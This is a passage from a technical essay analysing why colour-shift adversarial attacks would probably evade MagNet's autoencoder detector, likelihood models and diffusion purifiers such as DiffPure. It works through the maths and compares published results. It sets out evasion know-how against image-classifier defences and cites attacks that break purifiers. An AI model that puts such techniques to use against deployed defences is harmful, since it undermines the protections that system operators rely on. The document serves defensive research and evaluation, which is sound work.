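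Bouman and Heskes also found both kinds of failure with images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Its internal code had only two numbers, so they could search a grid of codes, decode each one into an image and measure how well the autoencoder reproduced it. One image, from a region with no training digits, had some features of the digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. (These must be totals rather than averages, because the mean squared error of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.) When they trained on 0 and 1 instead, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

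The size of these gaps is somewhat misleading, because a code of two numbers reproduces real digits badly. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point of training, and in some runs they vanished after one pass through the data and came back after the next. One region of low error outside the bulk of the data contained slanted 1s, which a detector should accept. These experiments therefore show that an autoencoder can accept strange images, but not that it usually does. MagNet's defender has only normal data, and Bouman and Heskes say that such a defender cannot reliably tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail.

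### Has the autoencoder just learned to copy everything?

An alternative explanation is that these autoencoders have learned to copy every input, normal or not. This behaviour, which some researchers call the "identical shortcut", would make reconstruction error useless for detection.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a tight bottleneck rules it out. Suppose the layer before the bottleneck has $D$ values and the bottleneck has $d$. With linear connections, copying everything requires a $D$-by-$d$ matrix $B$ and a $d$-by-$D$ matrix $C$ whose product is the identity matrix:

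$$BC = I$$

Requiring the product to equal the identity matrix gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknowns, so they conclude that this is impossible if $d < D/2$. In fact it is impossible whenever $d < D$, because the product has rank at most $d$ and the identity matrix has rank $D$.

But an autoencoder that can't copy everything may still copy images unlike its training data. The code in the MNIST experiments had only two numbers, far below the limit, and the failures still occurred. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) show an MNIST autoencoder that clearly hasn't learned to copy everything, since it fails on a picture of a shirt, but still reproduces plain black images and characters from other alphabets.

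Cai and colleagues accept this point and recommend making the code as small as the normal data allow. On one set of chest X-rays, they measured the chance that an abnormal image had a higher error than a normal one, where guessing would give 50%. Reducing the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised this chance from 60.5% to 72.9%, but reducing it to a single number lowered it to 66.5%. Even with 4 numbers, the abnormal image had the lower error in about 27% of comparisons.

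MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder lacks even this protection, because each of its hidden layers has as many values as the image. Only the noise that Meng and Chen added during training discourages it from copying everything.

### What denoising removes

To see what this noise teaches an autoencoder, consider the best possible linear denoiser. Along one principal component, suppose clean images vary around their average with variance $\lambda$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The denoiser multiplies the noisy value by some factor $k$. Its expected squared error is

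$$(1-k)^2 \lambda + k^2 \sigma^2$$

This is smallest when

$$k = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

If an attacker moves an image a distance $s$ along this component, the output moves by $ks$. The difference between input and output therefore changes by only

$$(1-k)s = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda + \sigma^2}\, s$$

The denoiser keeps changes in directions where ordinary images vary much more than the noise and removes those where they vary much less. MagNet's noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.025, so its variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.000625.

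Whether colour changes survive therefore depends on how much ordinary images vary in colour. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) applied PCA to 50,000 ImageNet objects, each resized to 40 by 40 pixels. The leading component, from dark images to bright ones, accounted for about 24% of the variance. The fourth, from orange to sky blue, accounted for 3.3%, and the twelfth, from violet to green, accounted for 1.24%. The rest of the top 15 mainly described patterns of light and dark.

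As a rough estimate, if these percentages also hold for CIFAR-10 and each of its 3,072 pixel values has a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 192, of which the orange–blue component has about 6.3. Moving an image 10 units along this component, about four standard deviations, changes the difference between input and output by only 0.001. Moving it the same distance along the violet–green component changes the difference by about 0.0026. But moving it a single unit along a fine-grained pattern in which ordinary images have a standard deviation of just 0.005 changes the difference by 0.96, because the denoiser removes nearly all of the added pattern.

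Colour may be a smaller part of natural variation than these figures suggest. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) reports a PCA of the simulated responses of the eye's three types of cone cell. The light–dark component had over ten times the variance of the next component, a colour contrast, and the other colour contrast had much less again. But a denoiser's response to a colour shift depends on how the colour variance compares with the noise, rather than with the variance in brightness. Even if the orange–blue component had a tenth of the variance assumed above, a move of 10 units would change the difference by only about 0.01.

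The calculation also suggests why MagNet does well against small pixel changes. According to *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), the variance of CIFAR-10 images falls off exponentially from the leading components to the later ones. People can't see an image's later components, but neural networks trained on them alone still classify images with some accuracy. An attacker can therefore fool a classifier by changing these components without anyone noticing, but a denoising autoencoder is good at removing such changes. People easily see a colour shift, but the autoencoder's training does little to make it remove one.

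### Smooth images have low errors

Experiments with real autoencoders show the same bias towards smooth images. Yoon and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and tested whether reconstruction error could distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from other kinds of image. The table gives the percentage chance that an image of another kind had a higher error than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

| Other images | Plain autoencoder | Denoising autoencoder |
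|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of faces | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Uniform grey | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Both autoencoders detected noise perfectly, but they reconstructed uniform grey images with lower error than almost any photograph. A uniform grey image is very easy to reproduce, even though it contains no object. The house-number images also had lower errors than most of the training photographs. Reconstruction error thus seems to depend heavily on how much fine detail an image contains.

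This does not happen with every dataset. In *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2023), an autoencoder trained on MNIST separated constant images from digits well, scoring 0.954 out of 1, perhaps because MNIST images are mostly black, with few areas of any other shade. A tighter bottleneck may not make an autoencoder discard colour changes. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, slight changes to a small code produced broad, smooth changes in the image, while larger codes also captured finer detail. Shrinking the code therefore seems to remove fine detail before smooth variation.

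None of these tests used colour-shifted photographs. Moving an image along a colour component would tint every pixel, including the grey ones, whereas a hue shift leaves grey pixels unchanged. Its effect therefore follows the outlines of coloured objects, which can be sharp. For one particular hue shift, however, we can work out exactly what happens to those outlines.

### A hue shift that leaves the error unchanged

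Shifting the hue by one third moves each pixel's red value into the green channel, its green value into the blue channel and its blue value into the red channel. Let $P$ be this rearrangement and $A$ the autoencoder. Suppose that $A$ treats the three channels alike, so that rearranging the channels before reconstruction gives the same result as rearranging them afterwards:

$$A(Px) = P A(x)$$

Then for any image $x$,

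$$\|Px - A(Px)\| = \|Px - PA(x)\| = \|P(x - A(x))\| = \|x - A(x)\|$$

The last step holds because $P$ only reorders the numbers, which does not change their L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. The shifted image therefore has exactly the same reconstruction error as the original, including the error at sharp outlines, so the detector accepts both images or neither.

The image itself can move a long way. Take a uniform 32 by 32 image in which every pixel is the orange-brown (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). The shift turns each pixel into (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), so the L2 distance between the two images is

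$$\sqrt{1024 \times (0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2)} = \sqrt{573.44} \approx 23.9$$

That is almost fourteen times the largest L2 distance that a pixel attack limited to 8 brightness levels can cover.

A plain green image is no less natural than a plain brown one, but the derivation counts against premise 3 because it also applies to photographs that a hue shift makes less natural. For example, a landscape with green grass and a blue sky becomes one with blue grass and a red sky. The set of natural images is not symmetric between the colour channels, but this autoencoder's error is, so the error is the same for both landscapes.

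An autoencoder has this symmetry if it applies the same filter to each channel separately, for example. It can also combine information from different channels, provided that it does so in the same way for each. A trained network has the symmetry only approximately, because it starts from random weights and its training photographs contain more of some colours than others. By the triangle inequality,

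$$\Big| \|Px - A(Px)\| - \|x - A(x)\| \Big| \le \|A(Px) - PA(x)\|$$

The right-hand side measures how far the network departs from the symmetry on a given image, and anyone with a trained copy of MagNet could compute it. If this value is much smaller than the gap between a typical image's error and the detection threshold, the detector will accept most shifted images.

The exact result covers hue shifts of one third and two thirds, but the attack draws its shifts at random. Shifting the same orange-brown by one sixth gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), which is not a rearrangement of the original values because the middle value is new. Any hue shift preserves the largest and smallest values, here 0.8 and 0.2, so the contrast within each pixel stays the same. This makes a large rise in reconstruction error unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

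Changes in saturation are less predictable. Lowering it brings the three channels closer together and probably makes an image easier to reproduce. Raising it can create colour noise in areas that were nearly grey. For example, two neighbouring pixels with values (0.60, 0.61, 0.60) and (0.61, 0.60, 0.60) look the same, but HSV assigns the first a green hue and the second a red one. Raising the saturation by 0.3 turns them into about (0.42, 0.61, 0.42) and (0.61, 0.42, 0.42), which are clearly green and clearly red. A denoising autoencoder would tend to smooth out such speckles, which would raise the reconstruction error. MagNet may therefore catch some images whose saturation has increased a lot. The attack tries small saturation shifts first and uses large ones only when those fail.

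### A blue frog in MagNet

Suppose an attacker shifts the colours in a photograph of a green frog on green leaves to blue, and the undefended classifier labels the result an airplane. Three parts of MagNet could prevent this mistake.

The first detector measures an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Each output pixel of the autoencoder depends only on the 7 by 7 patch of the image around it. Smooth blue patches are common in the training photographs, which include many skies and seas, and a patch that small rarely shows enough of the blue frog to identify the animal. The error is therefore probably low, because most of the image's patches resemble training patches even though the image as a whole is strange.

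Yoon and colleagues found a similar effect with digits. They trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tested them on the one left out. When they left out the 1, the autoencoder reproduced it better than the digits it was trained on in about 87% of comparisons. They suggest that an autoencoder can assemble the missing digit from parts of the others, as when a 4 and a 7 overlap to form something like a 9.

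The divergence detector then compares the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction. Since the reconstruction is also a blue frog, the classifier probably gives both images the same wrong label with similar confidence. Suppose there are only two classes, and the wrong one leads by 6 logits before reconstruction and 5.5 after. At a temperature of 10, the divergence is about 0.00007 nats. If the correct class had instead led by 6 logits after reconstruction, the divergence would be about 0.043 nats, roughly 600 times as high.

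This detector is more likely to catch an image close to a decision boundary, where even the autoencoder's small changes can alter the label. The colour search stops at the first shift that fools the classifier, so some of its images will be near a boundary. But it draws hues from the whole colour wheel rather than increasing the shift gradually, so others should be well past it.

If neither detector rejects the image, the reformer would have to turn the frog green again to undo the attack, but it has learned to preserve broad areas of colour. The classifier therefore receives a slightly smoother blue frog and probably still labels it "airplane".

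### The nearest experiments

This account of the blue frog is a prediction, because no published experiment appears to have tested the hue-and-saturation attack on MagNet. Meng and Chen did not include a colour attack in their tests. Hosseini and Poovendran expected colour-shifted images to evade defences that try to reverse an attacker's changes, but they tested the attack only on classifiers.

The closest evidence comes from tests of Natural Color Fool, in which Yuan and colleagues also ran the simpler hue-and-saturation attack. They made the colour-shifted images using the classifier Inception-v3 and tested them on another classifier, VGG-19, with and without cleaning them first. One cleaning method was ComDefend, a compression network that the survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes as closely related to MagNet. The table gives VGG-19's error rates, and the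 last column is the difference between the other two.

| Cleaning method | Unaltered images | Colour-shifted images | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 45.8% | 34.4 points |
| JPEG compression | 17.4% | 52.7% | 35.3 points |
| NRP | 16.8% | 53.7% | 36.9 points |
| ComDefend | 28.2% | 62.2% | 34.0 points |

The attack added between 34 and 37 points whether or not the image had been cleaned, so none of these methods seems to have reduced its effect. Converting the images to grey, which removes the colours, cut the effect to about 7 points.

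A denoising network called HGD seems to have done better, with an error rate of 11.5% on the colour-shifted images and 2.0% on unaltered ones. But Yuan and colleagues tested it with a different classifier and did not report how that classifier did without HGD, so it is unclear how much HGD contributed.

These results support the part of the prediction about the reformer. They do not show whether a detector would have rejected the images, because none of these defences includes one. The photographs were also much larger than CIFAR-10 images, and the cleaning networks differ from MagNet's.

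*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), an independent comparison, tested MagNet's detector without the reformer. The detector worked well when the attacks made large changes, as on MNIST and a dataset of house numbers. On CIFAR-10 the changes were smaller, and the adversarial images had reconstruction errors similar to those of ordinary images. A hue shift is also a large change, but it may still escape detection, because a large change raises the reconstruction error only if the autoencoder fails to copy it.

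### What would prove the prediction wrong

A fairly simple test of this prediction would be to train the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet as published, run the colour search against the undefended classifier and pass the successful images through the defence. If the prediction is right, the reconstruction-error detector, which allows 0.5% false positives, should reject only slightly more than 0.5% of the images in which only the hue has changed. The prediction would be refuted, at least for this autoencoder, if that detector rejected most of them, if the reformer restored the correct labels in most cases, or if a divergence detector caught most of the images.

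Another useful test would add random noise with the same L2 size as each colour shift to the original images. If the detector rejected nearly all of the noisy images but few of the colour-shifted ones, the size of the change could not explain the difference.

The detector could catch a colour-shifted image if the autoencoder reproduces rare colours badly. MagNet's network has only three filters per layer, which leaves it little room to represent both colour and fine detail, and training may favour the most common colours. Violet is a likely weak point, because when Alsallakh and colleagues repeated their PCA on Places365, a dataset of scenes, they did not find the violet–green component among the top 15. They attributed this to violet rarely dominating a scene. If MagNet's autoencoder dulls violet objects, the detector could catch hue shifts towards violet but accept shifts towards blue or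 orange.

Another kind of autoencoder could detect colour shifts by learning which colours are typical of each class. It would need to recognise the object from the whole image, and its code would have to be small enough that it filled in the object's usual colour instead of storing the one in the picture. Suppose a frog covers 400 pixels of (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), and a hue shift turns them into (0.2, 0.3, 0.6). If the autoencoder turned the frog green again, those pixels alone would give an L2 error of about 10.2, and the classifier might also label the output correctly. This would not work for cars, because they come in many colours and the autoencoder would not learn to turn a blue car red.

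## Whether a better model of natural images would catch them

MagNet probably accepts colour-shifted images because its autoencoder has learned to copy broad areas of colour. A model that represented natural images more accurately might reject them or restore their original colours, for example by turning a blue frog green again. Researchers have tried narrower autoencoders, models that estimate an image's probability, checks on an autoencoder's internal code, and diffusion models. They mostly tested these methods on pixel attacks and on datasets the models weren't trained on, so applying the results to colour shifts is partly inference.

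### A tighter bottleneck

An autoencoder with a smaller code can copy less. But a very small code blurs ordinary images too, so their reconstruction errors rise along with those of unusual ones. This may be why Cai and colleagues got worse results on chest X-rays with their smallest code.

The linear case gives an idea of what it would cost to remove colour this way. In the analysis by Alsallakh and colleagues, the orange–blue component ranked fourth, so an autoencoder that discards it can keep at most three components. The leading component held about 24% of the variance, so the first three hold at most 72%, and the autoencoder loses at least 28%. If the total variance on CIFAR-10 is about 192, as in the earlier estimate, the typical L2 error on an ordinary photograph is then at least

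$$\sqrt{0.28 \times 192} \approx 7.3$$

An attack that shifts each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels moves an image by at most 1.74, which would be hard to notice against that much blur.

Blurrier reconstructions raise MagNet's threshold and let more small attacks through. If the defender keeps the old threshold instead, the detector rejects many ordinary photographs. Either way, the classifier receives blurred images, which lowers its accuracy.

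Non-linear autoencoders can use a small code more efficiently than linear ones. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, shrinking the code seemed to remove fine detail before smooth variation, so colour would be among the last things lost.

### Likelihood in place of reconstruction error

A generative model such as PixelDefend's PixelCNN can estimate how probable an image is. In principle, an image with unnatural colours should get a low likelihood even if an autoencoder can copy it easily. Song and colleagues found low likelihoods for adversarial examples, but only for small changes to pixel values.

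Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such models also give low likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of image. Their main model, Glow, is a *normalising flow*, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$. Training pushes these numbers towards a simple Gaussian distribution, and the likelihood of the image follows from

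$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term measures how much the network stretches the space around $x$.

The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihoods.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
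| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform images | 0.589 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model trained only on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image, a factor of $2^{3300}$ in likelihood. A detector that rejects unlikely images would therefore reject ordinary photographs before house numbers.

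PixelCNN, the type of model behind PixelDefend, showed the same effect, as did variational autoencoders. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

### Why unfamiliar images can score higher

This can happen, for example, when the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ away from it. Images closer to the centre would therefore have a higher density than the training images.

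Nalisnick and colleagues argue that house numbers are in a similar position relative to CIFAR-10. If two datasets $q$ and $p$ have the same average image $x_0$, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\right]$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are their covariances. For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, the curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues could also raise the likelihood of either dataset by moving its pixel values towards mid-grey.

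Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied what normalizing flows learn. Each layer of a flow uses one part of the image to predict the rest, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. If the two parts form a chessboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which usually have similar colours. A flow trained on clothing could therefore predict the pixels of handwritten digits very well.

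They then hid half the image at a time, so neighbouring pixels were of little use. The first layer predicted the hidden half of a digit badly, as expected, but later layers predicted it almost perfectly. They concluded that the first layer had encoded information about the top half of the image in the bottom half, and that the next layer decoded it. The flow had learned a general way of passing on pixel values that worked on digits as well as clothes.

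Flows can tell two datasets apart if trained to, but ordinary training doesn't require it. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by narrowing the networks inside the layers, which made generic copying harder. Training the flow on high-level features instead of pixels also helped.

Image complexity accounts for much of the remaining pattern. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, measured complexity by an image's file size after lossless compression. They simplified CIFAR-10 photographs by averaging blocks of pixels and made others more complex by adding noise. In five kinds of flow, simpler images moved towards the dense centre of the Gaussian. An ideal code based on a model uses $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to encode an image, so a shorter code means a higher likelihood. Smooth images are therefore likely under almost any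 model that has learned that neighbouring pixels tend to match.

Two corrections had already been proposed, and Osada and colleagues found failures in both. One adds the image's complexity to its log-likelihood, so that simple images lose their advantage. The other, a *typicality test*, checks whether $z$ lies at the usual distance from the centre, and scores an image by

$$\big|\, \|z\| - \sqrt{d}\, \big|$$

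where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers also lay about 55.4 from the centre. Osada and colleagues think that their unfamiliarity pushes them outwards while their simplicity pulls them inwards, and that the two effects happen to cancel. A detector that treated complexity and latent likelihood as two separate variables caught all the unfamiliar datasets they tried.

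### The likelihood of a blue frog

A hue shift keeps the edges and textures of a photograph, so each pixel can still be predicted from its neighbours. It also leaves the image's complexity almost unchanged. A shift of one third of the hue circle only swaps the colour channels, so if the compression method treats each channel separately, the compressed file has exactly the same length. Correcting for complexity would therefore not help detect the shift.

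The unusual colour itself may reduce an image's likelihood very little. Suppose that blue is a thousand times less common than green for a frog and its surroundings. A model that predicts pixels in order, and has learned the distribution of natural images perfectly, would need about 10 extra bits when the blue first appeared. Further blue pixels would then be unsurprising given the earlier ones. Glow needs about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The faint disturbance from the PixelDefend example, which made every pixel value 1% less probable, adds about 44 bits, more than four times as many as the blue frog.

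Real models may lose more than 10 bits, for example if they predict textures badly in rare colours. The estimate still suggests why a likelihood test can detect faint noise but barely respond to a frog of the wrong colour.

The effect of changing saturation is harder to predict. The greying that raised likelihood in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments differs from lowering saturation in HSV. Removing all saturation from the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which is further from mid-grey. But an image with three identical channels is simpler, which would probably raise its likelihood anyway.

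### Checking the code as well as the output

Denouden and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a detector should also check whether an autoencoder's internal code is unusual. If the codes of the training images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the *Mahalanobis distance* of a code $z$ is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

$D(z)$ is the distance from the average code, measured in each direction relative to how much ordinary codes vary in that direction. The detector adds a multiple of $D(z)$ to the reconstruction error. Denouden and colleagues reported that this often improved detection.

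A better model of natural images fixes the simplest failure of a linear autoencoder, which is that it perfectly reproduces the distant point (100, 0). If the training points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is about 0.29, so the distant point's code is about 345 standard deviations from the mean.

A colour change is much less extreme. The earlier example moved an image about four standard deviations along the orange–blue component, which adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on average. If the code has 26 independent Gaussian values, the squared distance for ordinary images has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of about 7.2, so the change is noticeable. With 3,072 values, as in a hidden layer of MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder, the standard deviation is about 78, and the change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between images.

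The formula also treats the training codes as a single oval cloud. If they form two clusters, the point halfway between them can have a distance of zero, even though no training image is there. Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders can reproduce such in-between images well, so both parts of the score could miss them. The score may similarly miss a blue frog, because frogs and blue backgrounds are both common in the training data even if the combination is rare.

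Yoon and colleagues instead changed the training, so that the autoencoder becomes worse at reproducing unfamiliar images. Their *normalised autoencoder* turns the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-E(x)/T}\,dx$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply probability falls as the error rises. Because $\Omega$ sums over all possible images, reproducing everything well no longer pays: it raises $\Omega$ and lowers the probability of the training images. In practice, each training step

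1. lowers the error on some training images,
2. searches for other images that the autoencoder currently reproduces well,
3. raises the error on the images it has found.

The normalised autoencoder did much better than the plain one on the grey images and house numbers that had caused the worst failures on CIFAR-10. This method addresses the problem with premise 3 most directly, because it searches for images that break the premise and trains the autoencoder against them.

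To catch colour shifts, though, a normalised autoencoder's search has to find images with implausible colours, and its network has to distinguish them from plausible ones. Because MagNet's autoencoder works on small patches, raising its error on patches of a blue frog would also raise it on similar patches of sky or blue cars, and training on real images would then lower it again. The network would need to recognise objects as well as textures.

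### Adding noise and removing it again

*Diffusion models* generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a projection defence called DiffPure. It has no detector. Given an attacked image $x_a$, the defence

1. adds random noise,
2. uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step,
3. gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

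The noisy image is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $t^*$ runs from 0, for no noise, to 1, for practically nothing but noise. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual settings, this is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to pixel values between 0 and 1. That is more than five times the largest change the attacker may make to any value.

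The DiffPure paper proves that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Too much noise also removes the object, so the level is chosen to drown out the attack but leave the label recognisable. Against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable adversarially trained network.

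DiffPure needs no adversarial examples for training, so it should also work on unfamiliar attacks. Nie and colleagues tested this with StAdv, which bends an image slightly instead of altering pixel values independently. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L-infinity | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
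| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure did slightly better against StAdv than a network trained on that attack. But none of the three attacks changes colours across whole objects, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. They attribute this to diffusion models' sensitivity to image colours.

### Why the frog stays blue

Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel averages out over large areas. Suppose the frog covers 400 pixels, and the hue shift has raised their blue values from 0.2 to 0.6. With noise of 0.17 per pixel, the frog's average blue value is uncertain by only $0.17/\sqrt{400} = 0.0085$. The change in colour is 47 times as large, so the frog is still clearly blue in the noisy image.

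A formula that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, take from earlier work makes this more precise. For an ideal diffusion model, the probability that an input $x$ comes out as the image $\hat{x}$ is proportional to

$$p(\hat{x}) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ the noise level, here 0.17. The purifier thus favours images that are probable, but also close to the input.

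Undoing a pixel attack with an L2 size of 1.74 reduces the logarithm of the second factor by about 52. If the attack lowered the probability of each pixel value by 2%, undoing it also raises $\log p(\hat{x})$ by about 62, more than offsetting that reduction, so the clean image is the more probable output.

Changing the frog's colour from (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) back to (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) moves the image a distance of about 10.2, which reduces the logarithm by about 1,800. If green frogs are a thousand times as common as blue ones, that adds back only 6.9. To make the two outputs equally likely, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7, nearly three times the whole range from black to white, which would obscure most of the frog.

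Diffusion models may still handle unusual colours poorly, despite the calculation. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other images. Three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy from the recolouring as Chen and Lu's own purifier, a network trained to restore clean images from attacked ones.

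Chen and Lu explain that classifiers are often trained on images with randomly altered colours, but diffusion models usually aren't, because they would learn to generate unnatural pictures. A diffusion purifier therefore pulls a recoloured photograph towards its own training data, which may damage details the classifier needs without restoring the original colours. Chen and Lu propose a different purifier, but they tested it only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so their results don't show how well it would resist attacks that were.

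### Stronger tests of diffusion purification

Attacking DiffPure directly means computing how each change to the input affects the output after all the denoising steps. This takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated it with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one when computing gradients. They also averaged the gradients over 20 random noise draws, since DiffPure adds different noise each time.

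With projected gradient descent, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.4% to 46.8%. Under AutoAttack, the standard test, its accuracy was 63.6%. Lee and Kim also tested DISCO, a purifier trained to restore attacked images, much like the one Chen and Lu later proposed. DISCO's accuracy fell from 47.2% to zero.

*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure for DiffPure, 45.8% under an attack that used the full gradient. Nie and colleagues had published 71.3% for the same setting.

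The shortcut that defeated PixelDefend, treating purification as if it changed nothing when computing gradients, is much weaker against diffusion purifiers. It left DiffPure at 81.5% in Lee and Kim's comparison. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to poor gradients, because diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. The paper also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's changes. Smoothing would do little to a colour shift that is already smooth.

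These evaluations usually purify each adversarial image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until the random noise turns out favourably. If an image fools the system 10% of the time, ten independent attempts succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

When Kassis and colleagues allowed for repeated attempts and corrected errors in earlier gradient code, accuracy fell below 17.2%. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies helped, but only against attacks with the usual limits on pixel changes. They then designed an attack that alters neighbouring pixels together, producing broad, low-frequency changes. It reduced accuracy to about zero even with majority voting.

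This last attack is the most informative about colour shifts. Kassis and colleagues argue that noise dilutes large changes to individual pixels, so an attacker should make subtle changes to many pixels at once. A hue shift also changes neighbouring pixels together, though far more visibly. The attack shows that broad changes can survive purification, but it optimises those changes against the purifier, so an unoptimised hue shift might not do as well.

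### Diffusion purification in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to better balance removing attacks with preserving images. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) confirms on ImageNet that more noise makes the defence more robust but lowers accuracy on clean images. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, add more noise both before and during denoising, with a correction that keeps the result close to the input. They report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 levels, about two points above the previous best. Lee and Kim's results suggest that AutoAttack may overstate the robustness of such defences.

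Sometimes adding more noise barely reduces accuracy on clean images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested purifiers on pictures of online shop pages that AI agents read. Raising the noise level from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy under grey-box attack from 33.3% to 75.0%, while accuracy on clean pages fell only from 91.5% to 90.5%. Adapting the noise to each page gave no further improvement.

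Another approach adjusts the image repeatedly until a diffusion model rates it as natural. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine a heavily denoised version $u_c$, which has lost more of the attack, with a lightly denoised version $u_f$, which keeps more detail. In the two-version form, each step moves the image towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore. On CIFAR-10, this kept 88.3% accuracy under an L-infinity attack that used approximate gradients, compared with 51.3% for DiffPure. Under a different attack that followed the whole purification process, on 128 images, it kept 71.1%.

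They also ran the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* on 64 images. A version of DiffPure scored 0%, while two newer purifiers scored 85.4% and 90.1%. Both newer purifiers include a model of typical attacks trained on adversarial examples, so they do not meet MagNet's aim of learning only from ordinary images. Without such a model or extra stabilisation, TARO was much weaker against L2 attacks, at 69.2%, and Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that it has more trouble correcting smoother, more widely spread distortions. Colour shifts are smoother still, and if $u_c$ and $u_f$ both show a blue frog, no value of $\gamma$ will make it green.

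The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) still describes DiffPure as the canonical diffusion defence for images, and notes that attacks which follow the full denoising process can break it. The newer methods are more promising against pixel attacks, but their best results come from small samples, and determined attackers have had little time to try to break them.

### Unusual colours in ordinary photographs

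A model that learned which colours suit which objects could do better than any of these. It would recognise the frog and reject the image because frogs are rarely blue. But it could also reject unaltered images, since some frogs are blue, and coloured stage lights, sunsets and underwater cameras all produce strange colours.

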